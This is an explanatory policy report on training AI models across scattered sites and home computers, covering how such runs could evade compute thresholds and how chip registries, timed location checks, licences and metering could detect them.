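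A real run followed the simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. Those connections link data centres and are at least 30 times faster than a typical home upload, so the run is better evidence of what a company with several sites could do than of what volunteers could do.

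These links are also far slower than the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty. In the team's simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, 0.84 Gbit/s was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time when a training step took one second, and 0.17 Gbit/s was enough when a step took five seconds. A site with slower chips can use a slower connection, so connection speed is a poor guide to whether a site could be taking part in a run.

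### Why home computers are harder to use

All the methods described so far need a complete copy of the model at every node. This is rarely a problem for a data centre, but a gaming card with 24 GB of memory can hold a model of only about 1.6 billion parameters, at the 14 to 16 bytes per parameter that Rahman's configurations imply. DiLoCo needs more memory still. Conventional training stores three numbers for each parameter, while DiLoCo stores five because it also keeps the last shared version and its momentum. The streaming method can move most of the extra data to the computer's ordinary memory, but the three basic numbers stay on the card.

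The alternative is to split the model itself. SWARM, a method from 2023, gives each node a few of the model's layers. A node runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next layers. Gradients travel back along the same chain. No participant has to hold the whole model, and the system can route work around a node that fails.

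Splitting a model across nodes creates a great deal of traffic, because activations and gradients have to travel for every batch rather than once in 100 steps. Making each layer twice as wide helps a little, because it doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so the nodes spend a larger share of their time computing. The SWARM paper calls this the square-cube law.

A home connection is too slow to send uncompressed activations from one computer to the next. If a layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, an upload of 80 Mbit/s can carry only about 1,200 tokens a second, while pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens. Activations are harder to compress than updates because each layer works on the output of the one before, so small errors build up along the chain. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by restricting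 the activations in advance to a small set of possible directions. A node can then send a short description from which the next node reconstructs the full activations. The researchers, at the start-up Pluralis, report up to 100 times less traffic. In their tests, models of around a billion parameters learned as well on low-end cards connected at 80 Mbit/s as on a data-centre system with links of 100 Gbit/s.

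*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* goes further and gives each block of layers its own training goal, so a worker needs only a few gigabytes and never waits for the rest of the model. The evidence comes from very small models, but the simulations help show what happens when people switch off their home computers, which is another weakness of using them. When 86% of updates arrived before the deadline, the model was as good as one trained in lockstep, though the run took almost five times as long. Quality dropped sharply once participation fell below about 60%. A volunteer network therefore has to either wait for its slowest members or lose their work.

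### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning after pretraining needs much less communication, because most of the work is generating attempts, which computers can do separately. Kryś and colleagues say it can involve up to 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, whereas in pretraining every forward pass comes with a backward pass. Generating attempts also takes less memory because the computer does not store gradients. For example, they say a single Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory can run a model of 671 billion parameters.

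Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, used this division of labour to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with more than 800 nodes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), its report on the run, describes three roles:

- Inference workers, which can be consumer cards, generate attempts at problems.
- Validators check that the attempts really came from the right model and that nobody has tampered with them.
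- Training workers collect the approved attempts, update the model and send out the new version.

An attempt is only text, so a worker uploads very little. It must download each new version of the model, which is about 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but it can keep using the old version during the download. According to Epoch AI, such methods still work with attempts from a model two to five versions out of date. In INTELLECT-2, the inference workers did about four times as much computing as the training workers.

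The training workers still need enough memory for gradients and the full model, so INTELLECT-2 was not trained on home computers alone. Later tests suggested that it performed worse than the model Prime Intellect started from, although Kryś and colleagues note that the cause could be a weakness of reinforcement learning in general rather than of distributing it across computers. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

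Even so, regulators should expect this kind of training to spread first. It starts from a model someone else has already paid to pretrain, so the extra compute may be far below any run threshold that counts it separately from pretraining.

### What the savings cost

Copies of a model, called learners, drift apart when they train separately. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the changes made by different learners were almost at right angles to one another, meaning that each had moved in a direction nearly unrelated to the rest. Averaging M such changes gives a change only 1/√M as long, so with 16 learners the shared model moves a quarter as far as each learner did. The team now averages the lengths and directions separately, which helped considerably. Going from 8 to 16 learners still lowered the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 37.6% to 33.6%, while the text score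 did not change.

The original DiLoCo experiments had already shown diminishing returns from adding nodes. Training on 64 nodes instead of 8, with each doing the same amount of work, used eight times as much compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurements, published in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, tuning the settings for each, and then trained two larger models with up to four copies. The table shows how DiLoCo's prediction error differed from conventional training's.

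| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears, though the four-copy result got slightly worse between 4 and 10 billion parameters. Comparing DiLoCo with conventional training slightly understates the penalty for using several copies, because DiLoCo's outer step is useful in itself. Even with a single copy, which saves no communication between sites, DiLoCo beat conventional training at every size. Measured against single-copy DiLoCo, the penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters is about 1.5% rather than 1.1%.

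A penalty of 1 or 2% sounds negligible, but prediction error falls so slowly with compute that recovering it is expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one copy to eight raises L by about 2.4%. To offset that increase, a developer would need a model about 28% larger, trained on 28% more text, which takes roughly 1.6 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times from the same study.

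Epoch AI then estimates that 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a centralised run, by applying the factor of 1.5 again for every eightfold increase in nodes. The formula above gives almost nine times. The 1.5 is a fair reading of measurements, but the study stopped at eight copies, so neither estimate rests on an experiment anywhere near 10,000 nodes. Epoch AI describes its extrapolation as naive, and the sixfold figure is a guess at the order of magnitude. Charles and colleagues found that other formulas predicted their largest tuned models better than the one above, and they left the right form as an open problem.

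Extrapolating from the number of nodes may also be a mistake, because the penalty depends on the number of separate copies of the model. Several machines can share one copy if they have fast links or split the model as SWARM does. A network of 10,000 cards might hold only a few hundred copies, though this would increase traffic within each group.

One real run, INTELLECT-1, gives a rough check on the smaller figure. Epoch AI found that the model's test results were about level with those of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. This suggests a modest loss, but it is only one comparison, and Qwen2.5-Coder is specialised for programming.

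Inefficiency works in the regulator's favour under a run threshold, because the law counts all the arithmetic, including the part that drift and compression waste. If the sixfold penalty were right, a network of 10,000 nodes that used 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model about as good as a centralised run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A network would therefore have to go well past the threshold to match a centralised model trained right at it.

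## How large fragmented runs are and could become

No decentralised run has yet come near 10²⁵ FLOP, let alone exceeded it by enough to make up for these losses. The largest as of early December 2026, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for a training run, a two-hundredth of California's, and a two-thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that EconoTimes gives for leading models. Companies have trained much larger models across several of their own data centres.

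### The record so far

The table lists the main attempts to pretrain a language model over the internet. The compute figures follow from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s in all |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants, each holding the whole model |
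| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Open to anyone; about 17 contributors at a time, with eight or more B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | Open to anyone; 330 nodes, mostly consumer cards |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 48 rented A100s in five data centres |

Apart from Orion-100B, all of these runs fall between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty would require approval and monitoring.

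Data-centre chips did most of the computing. A copy of the Consilience model would take up around 600 GB during training, far more than any gaming card holds. Covenant-72B was open to anyone in principle, but each participant needed eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, which exceeds MIRI's cluster threshold of 16, so every participant would have had to register. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and the organisers capped each round at 20. An investigator would have had to trace a few dozen well-equipped parties rather than thousands of hobbyists.

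Lidin and colleagues compared three of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, Consilience 24.2% and Covenant-72B 67.1%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model about the same size as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. The comparison with Llama 2 is not controlled, since Covenant-72B had newer and probably better data. Still, it is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

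Pluralis-8B is the best test so far of training on consumer hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, so that each volunteer held only one, and kept the run going for 40 days while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Prediction error stayed close to that of a centralised run. The network processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform, which is about 22% utilisation and 63% of what a centralised H100 system achieved. The run used less than a tenth of the compute of Consilience or Covenant-72B. It also depended on Pluralis, whose software controlled which nodes could join and whose servers saved copies of the model, so an authority could have approached the company.

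Orion-100B has more parameters than any of the others, and Cruz calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. But it used only about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. The developers stopped it after two days because of the cost, when the model had seen about 0.05% of the text that the Chinchilla study would recommend for its size. At the speed it reached, the network would have needed roughly 60 years of uninterrupted training to get to 10²⁵ FLOP. But the run shows that a 100-billion-parameter model can be split across single chips in different places and train at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data centre.

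Announcements are a poor guide to what these networks will deliver. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B, now renamed Teutonic, planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May. By August it had dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a 10-billion-parameter model developed through an open competition. A larger design existed, but its parameters were still random numbers, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. That design uses about 7.3 billion of its 110 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's total.

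### Testing the forecast of rapid growth

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training used about a thousand times as much compute but was growing only about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, though it thought this unlikely within the decade.

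The calculation is easy to check. If the gap is G and the two growth rates are 20 and 5, the gap closes by a factor of four each year:

t = ln(G) / ln(20/5)

If the gap is exactly 1,000-fold, catching up would take 5.0 years. Epoch AI's answer corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, which is within the rounding of its estimates. The growth rate matters more. A 600,000-fold increase over four and a half years is growth of 20-fold a year, but over five years it is only 14-fold a year, and at that rate catching up would take 6.6 years.

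The first year has not followed the trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Covenant-72B used. If the baseline is instead the 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP that the formula gives for Consilience, the record grew by a factor of 1.7. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Records grow in jumps, and one run could return growth to the trend, but a year with almost no growth is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

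Recalculated from December 2026, with leading models at 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap is a factor of about 2,100. Decentralised training would catch up in 5.5 years if it returned to growing 20-fold a year, in 11 years if it grew 10-fold a year, and never if it grew 5-fold a year.

Such runs could cross a fixed legal threshold much sooner, and a regulator has more reason to care about when that happens than about this race. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Decentralised training would grow that much in one year at the forecast rate, or in just under two years if it grew only as fast as the frontier. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.8 years at the forecast rate or 3.3 years at the frontier's rate.

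Internet speed is unlikely to stop fragmented runs from growing. Epoch AI calculated that better compression would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model 8 times larger, which would take 64 times the compute if the amount of training text grew by the same factor. Covenant-72B is good evidence for the estimate of model size. It was 7.2 times larger than INTELLECT-1, and its nodes spent only 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of training. But it used only 8 times the compute, because it was trained on about the same amount of text. Lidin and colleagues, who trained it, also had to lengthen the training schedule partway through because fewer participants joined than expected.

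### How much computing a network could attract

Epoch AI estimated how much training networks could grow by looking at how much hardware other projects had gathered. It concluded that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster.

The lower end of Epoch AI's range comes from Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated the Covenant network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this looks about ten times too high. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues published imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶, and 9 × 10¹⁷ exceeds the combined 16-bit peak of the chips that the average number of participants were expected to bring. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's range better, since Folding@home's peak was 35 times 7 × 10¹⁶ but less than three times 9 × 10¹⁷. At the lower speed, the network was roughly 4,000 times slower than a leading data centre, whereas Epoch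 AI had calculated 300 times.

The upper end of the range comes from a comparison with Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the equipment that runs Bitcoin's network at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's chips cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a system of automatic payments can attract. Work is also harder to check in training than in Bitcoin, where anyone can check a miner's work almost instantly. The validator in Covenant-72B had to test contributions on samples of data to see whether they improved the model, and it could test only some of them. The future of training networks therefore seems much more likely to resemble Folding@home than Bitcoin.

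Epoch AI estimated the world's existing stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest single data centre held less than 2% of them. Some of the other chips must be idle at any moment, but nobody knows how many, and their owners would need a reason to lend them.

### Why recruiting home computers is the hard part

A consumer card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would complete about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take about 23,000 cards, assuming no losses. People own millions of gaming cards, so enough hardware exists.

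Judging by the Pluralis-8B run, the real number would probably be higher. At that run's 22% utilisation, a card needs a peak of about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to sustain 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is nearly a quarter of an H100's peak, and only the fastest gaming cards come close. The Pluralis network averaged about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s while it was running. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take a network 130 times as fast, or about 44,000 nodes if each contributed as much as Pluralis's did.

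Such a network would also have to split each copy of the model across more home computers than anyone has tried. The Chinchilla rule gives a model of about 290 billion parameters for 10²⁵ FLOP. Training one copy would take more than 4,000 GB of memory, so the network would have to spread it over at least 170 cards with 24 GB each, whereas Pluralis used seven stages. Intermediate results would have to pass through all those homes and back again for every batch.

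Even if engineers solved that, they would still have to persuade tens of thousands of people to take part. Over 100 days, a card drawing 400 watts uses 960 kilowatt-hours, and its owner cannot play demanding games on it. Participants also have to stay connected. In tests with smaller models, Avraham and colleagues found that training worsened when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in an exchange, though it recovered once the system removed the failing nodes.

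Paying people would help, but it would be expensive. Cruz reports renting A100s for $1.25 an hour. At that price and with Orion-100B's efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $44 million. A volunteer network has to raise that money or find people willing to donate computing of similar value.

The Covenant network paid its contributors in the cryptocurrency of Bittensor, the blockchain it ran on, so its supply of computing depended on the currency's price. BlockEden.xyz reports that in April 2026 the founder of Covenant AI quit Bittensor and sold about $10 million of the currency, and the price fell by more than 20%. Other participants then restarted the network from its published code. If a regulator orders a company to stop running such a network, the users may therefore carry on without the company.

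An organisation that wants to keep its training secret cannot ask 23,000 strangers for help, so it would have to buy or rent the chips itself.

### What the simulation of undeclared sites can establish

Rahman simulated an organisation that does this, with every site below the registration size. He estimated that secretly reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $31 million, and 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion.

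Both figures depend heavily on extrapolation. The experiments behind them stopped at 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters, but some of the scenarios have up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B tested a larger model, but combined at most 20 contributions per round. The loss from averaging many copies, usually the largest loss in the simulation, has therefore not been tested at the scale where it matters most. Rahman considers it a robust finding that fragmented training can cross the thresholds, but warns that the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP are substantially uncertain.

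Some of his assumptions favour the evader. The simulated organisation never runs out of good training text, although the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. All its sites finish their work on time, and it can train for up to two years undetected.

That time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending. When they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who began earlier, so a long run wastes money. Rahman calculates a limit of about four and a half months at today's rates. The two-year limit assumes a treaty that has slowed yearly growth to 6% for hardware performance per dollar, 50% for training efficiency and 3% for spending.

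This affects the cost of evading the EU's and California's thresholds, because neither law slows progress in that way. A developer could still train for two years, but the model would be out of date by the end. Finishing in four and a half months would take more than five times as much hardware. Secretly passing 10²⁵ FLOP with a model still worth having would then cost at least $160 million. A large company or a government could afford that, but not many others could.

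Other errors run in the opposite direction. Rahman originally assumed that nodes could compress their updates 16-fold, but training Covenant-72B used 146-fold compression with little apparent loss. His targets also exclude the compute lost by spreading out the work. A law counts all the arithmetic, so a real run would cross the legal threshold sooner than the simulation implies. The costs are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

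### More capability below a fixed threshold

Even if fragmented runs stopped growing, they would produce better models each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 will need:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year
- 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years
- 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years

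On this estimate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models in a little under three years without using more chips. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take about 16 months.

There are signs that progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss here is a model's prediction error on computer code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

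A model's loss can fall faster because of better algorithms or because the company uses more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, disagrees with METR's presentation of the data and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. If so, the jump was a single catch-up rather than a new, faster trend.

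If gw is right, the figures are little help in estimating what someone could train below a fixed threshold. If efficiency explains most of the change, thresholds are becoming less effective faster than the factor of three implies. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing the compute used for each model, as well as the published losses. A cautious regulator should treat three times a year as a central estimate and recognize that the true figure may be higher.

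Small and fragmented runs may not benefit fully from this progress. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little at low compute and much more at high compute. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a volunteer network has to wait until someone publishes or rediscovers them. Both effects delay when a run below the threshold can match a given frontier model, but neither prevents it.

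How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced developers can stay where it is or rise, because the frontier advances too. One meant to prevent anyone from developing a particular dangerous ability unmonitored, like the threshold in MIRI's treaty, has to fall as training improves.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits partly in terms of loss, which would automatically account for better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model later learns through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that spreads most easily across distant computers. Measuring loss also requires access to the model. A cooperating company can provide that access, but for an undeclared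 run the regulator must first find the chips.

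## Registering and locating chips

A training run split among fifty towns needs at least as many chips as the same run in a single building, and usually more. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over connections of 100 Mbit/s costs about three times as much as doing so in one place. A regulator who tracks chips can therefore look for missing hardware without knowing in advance which sites work together.

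### How complete the count must be

Rahman's cheapest configurations for a secret run of up to two years need the following numbers of chips, in H100-equivalents:

- 32 for 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's proposed ban begins
- 544 for 10²⁵ FLOP
- about 75,000 for 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million chips, so the 10²⁶ run would use about one chip in 200 and the 10²⁵ run about one in 29,000. A registry that accounted for 99% of all chips would leave 157,000 unexplained, which is twice as many as the 10²⁶ run needs and almost 300 times as many as the 10²⁵ run needs. Most of the missing chips would be broken or held by people unconnected to any evader, and an evader would still have to collect enough of them. But counting chips is a better defence against very large hidden runs than against small ones.

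### A chip's record from factory to scrap

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares a chip registry to the systems that track medicines. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have makers, sellers and resellers all report to it. A full record would have five stages:

1. Manufacture: the factory gives each chip a unique identity, such as a cryptographic key in its hardware, and reports it. This is the easiest stage to police, since fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced chips as of 2023.
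2. First sale: the seller reports the buyer, the quantity and the destination.
3. Installation: the buyer declares the site and the intended use, and officials compare this with shipping and warehouse records.
4. Transfer or resale: both parties report the change, and the new owner takes over the entry.
5. Scrapping: the owner reports that the chip has left service, and someone independent confirms its destruction. Without that check, an owner could explain any missing chip as broken.

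Resale is the hardest stage to follow. NVIDIA sells some chips directly to their users, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that under US export law, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for a later diversion unless they knew of the reseller's plans. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning of them. Foreign resellers are liable too, but US officials may need another government's help to see their records. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

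No country yet has a registry like this. The closest scheme in force is the US Data Center Validated End User program, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, approves foreign operators in advance. Approved operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other buyers, BIS has records of what companies shipped in total, but not of what is at a site today.

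Inspectors also have to compare the records with the actual machines. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace machines that were already gone. One allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that equipment works and, on arrival, to check the company representatives' credentials against those the company submitted beforehand. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

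### Gathering the chips that already exist

A registry that recorded only new chips as they left the factory would take years to cover most of the world's chips. MIRI's draft treaty therefore starts with the existing stock. Each government would find the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and either monitor them in place or move them to a monitored facility. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. To find the smaller clusters, governments could require owners to report them, check distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. International inspectors would oversee these efforts.

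MIRI's drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Under the draft, governments need only make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of chips outside large clusters. The drafters expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for after the initial collection. Rahman's results make this approach look like a mistake, because 34 sites of 16 chips each would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Registering every data-centre chip, including those at exempt sites, would address the threat better.

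### Checking a location with timed signals

A registry lists where chips should be, and timed signals can test whether they are really there. The method is called delay-based location verification:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and replies at once. Another device cannot answer for it without the key.
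3. The landmark measures the round-trip time, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie in the area where all their circles overlap.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the general formula:

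r = ½ × t × κ × c

A chip's distance from a landmark, a server at a known location, is at most the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which gives a limit of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. A regulator who wants certainty should use 150 km, the limit at the speed of light, since radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the landmark and so cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

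An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one might mean a distant chip, a busy network or deliberate delay, so the landmarks need to be near the places where chips are supposed to be. In the tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located a new B200 chip to within 79 km where there were many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which compares the delays with past measurements and picks the most likely location. This gives a statistical estimate without the certainty of the physical limit.

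The equipment is ordinary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a software-only version seemed feasible and fairly cheap. It estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but still prefers timed signals, backed by physical inspections, to video inspections and the other alternatives. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres for security.

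These checks suit export control, where knowing the country is often enough. An inspector looking for a fragmented run needs an address, and a circle with a radius of 79 km covers almost 20,000 square kilometres. Rahman argues that location checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training, because the authorities could trace the sites and would notice if many chips stopped responding. This is plausible for a run that needs 75,000 chips but doubtful for one that needs 544. If even 1% of the world's chips stopped responding each year because of failure or retirement, that would be 157,000 chips, and another 544 would not stand out. The checks also give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They work best with a registry, which can supply the address and the owner's name.

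### Licences, network limits and meters

Other hardware-enabled mechanisms would control or record what a chip does. Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which its owner must renew with an authority. Samar Ansari reviews the designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In one design, from the research organisation RAND, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Another would place thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An organisation with hidden sites could not renew its licences without revealing that it had the chips.

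Limits on which chips may communicate are much less promising. One proposal would let chips exchange data quickly within an authorised group, but limit them to less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it. That cap is 8 Gbit/s, which is 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's model and faster than the links in Google's four-region run. It would stop someone from joining many small groups into a conventional cluster, but low-communication training could continue almost unhindered.

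On-chip metering would count the operations each chip performs. H100s already contain counters for this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. A stronger design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in or out.

Meters count operations, the quantity a run threshold is set in, but a single reading would not reveal a fragmented run. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in two years. Ignoring losses, 400 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and each one's meter would show the same total as the meter on any other busy chip. The regulator would have to add up the readings for each owner and then find out which operations went into the same model. The second step requires a way to distinguish training from other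 work.

### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table gives the most relevant ratings.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use against fragmented training |
|---|---|---|
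| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Confirms that registered chips are present |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Adds up each owner's chips across all sites |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Finds the approximate area, given nearby landmarks |
| Tamper-resistant location checks | Requires R&D | The same, against owners who attack the chip |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Totals the compute of each registered owner |
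| Hardware licences and off-switches | Requires R&D | Stop or slow chips without a licence |
| Network limits built into chips | Speculative | Slight, since training can use slow links |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. A programme that started now would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, it would by then have dropped by a factor of at least 400, and a metering rule written today would need a much lower threshold.

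Estimates for location checks vary more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years for tracking by timed signals, or less than one year to add location checks to chips that already had a FlexHEG processor. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce timed signals in about a year. Their estimate seems reasonable for export enforcement, where a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. A treaty between rivals would need stronger protection against tampering.

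### Gaps in coverage

Building better security into new chips would still leave a large stock of existing chips without it. A software update could add location checks to H100s, but the H100's protection against reinstalling older software is probably too weak for a treaty. Older chips often have no suitable security features. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes a partial remedy that identifies a chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a built-in key, but it requires the owner's cooperation. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments also showed that one training run can mix generations of chips, so the old stock would remain useful. MIRI's drafters are fairly optimistic and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

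Smuggled chips would be missing from the registry or listed under the wrong owner. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that over 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If they were comparable to H100s, that one route carried about 15 times as many as Rahman's secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need.

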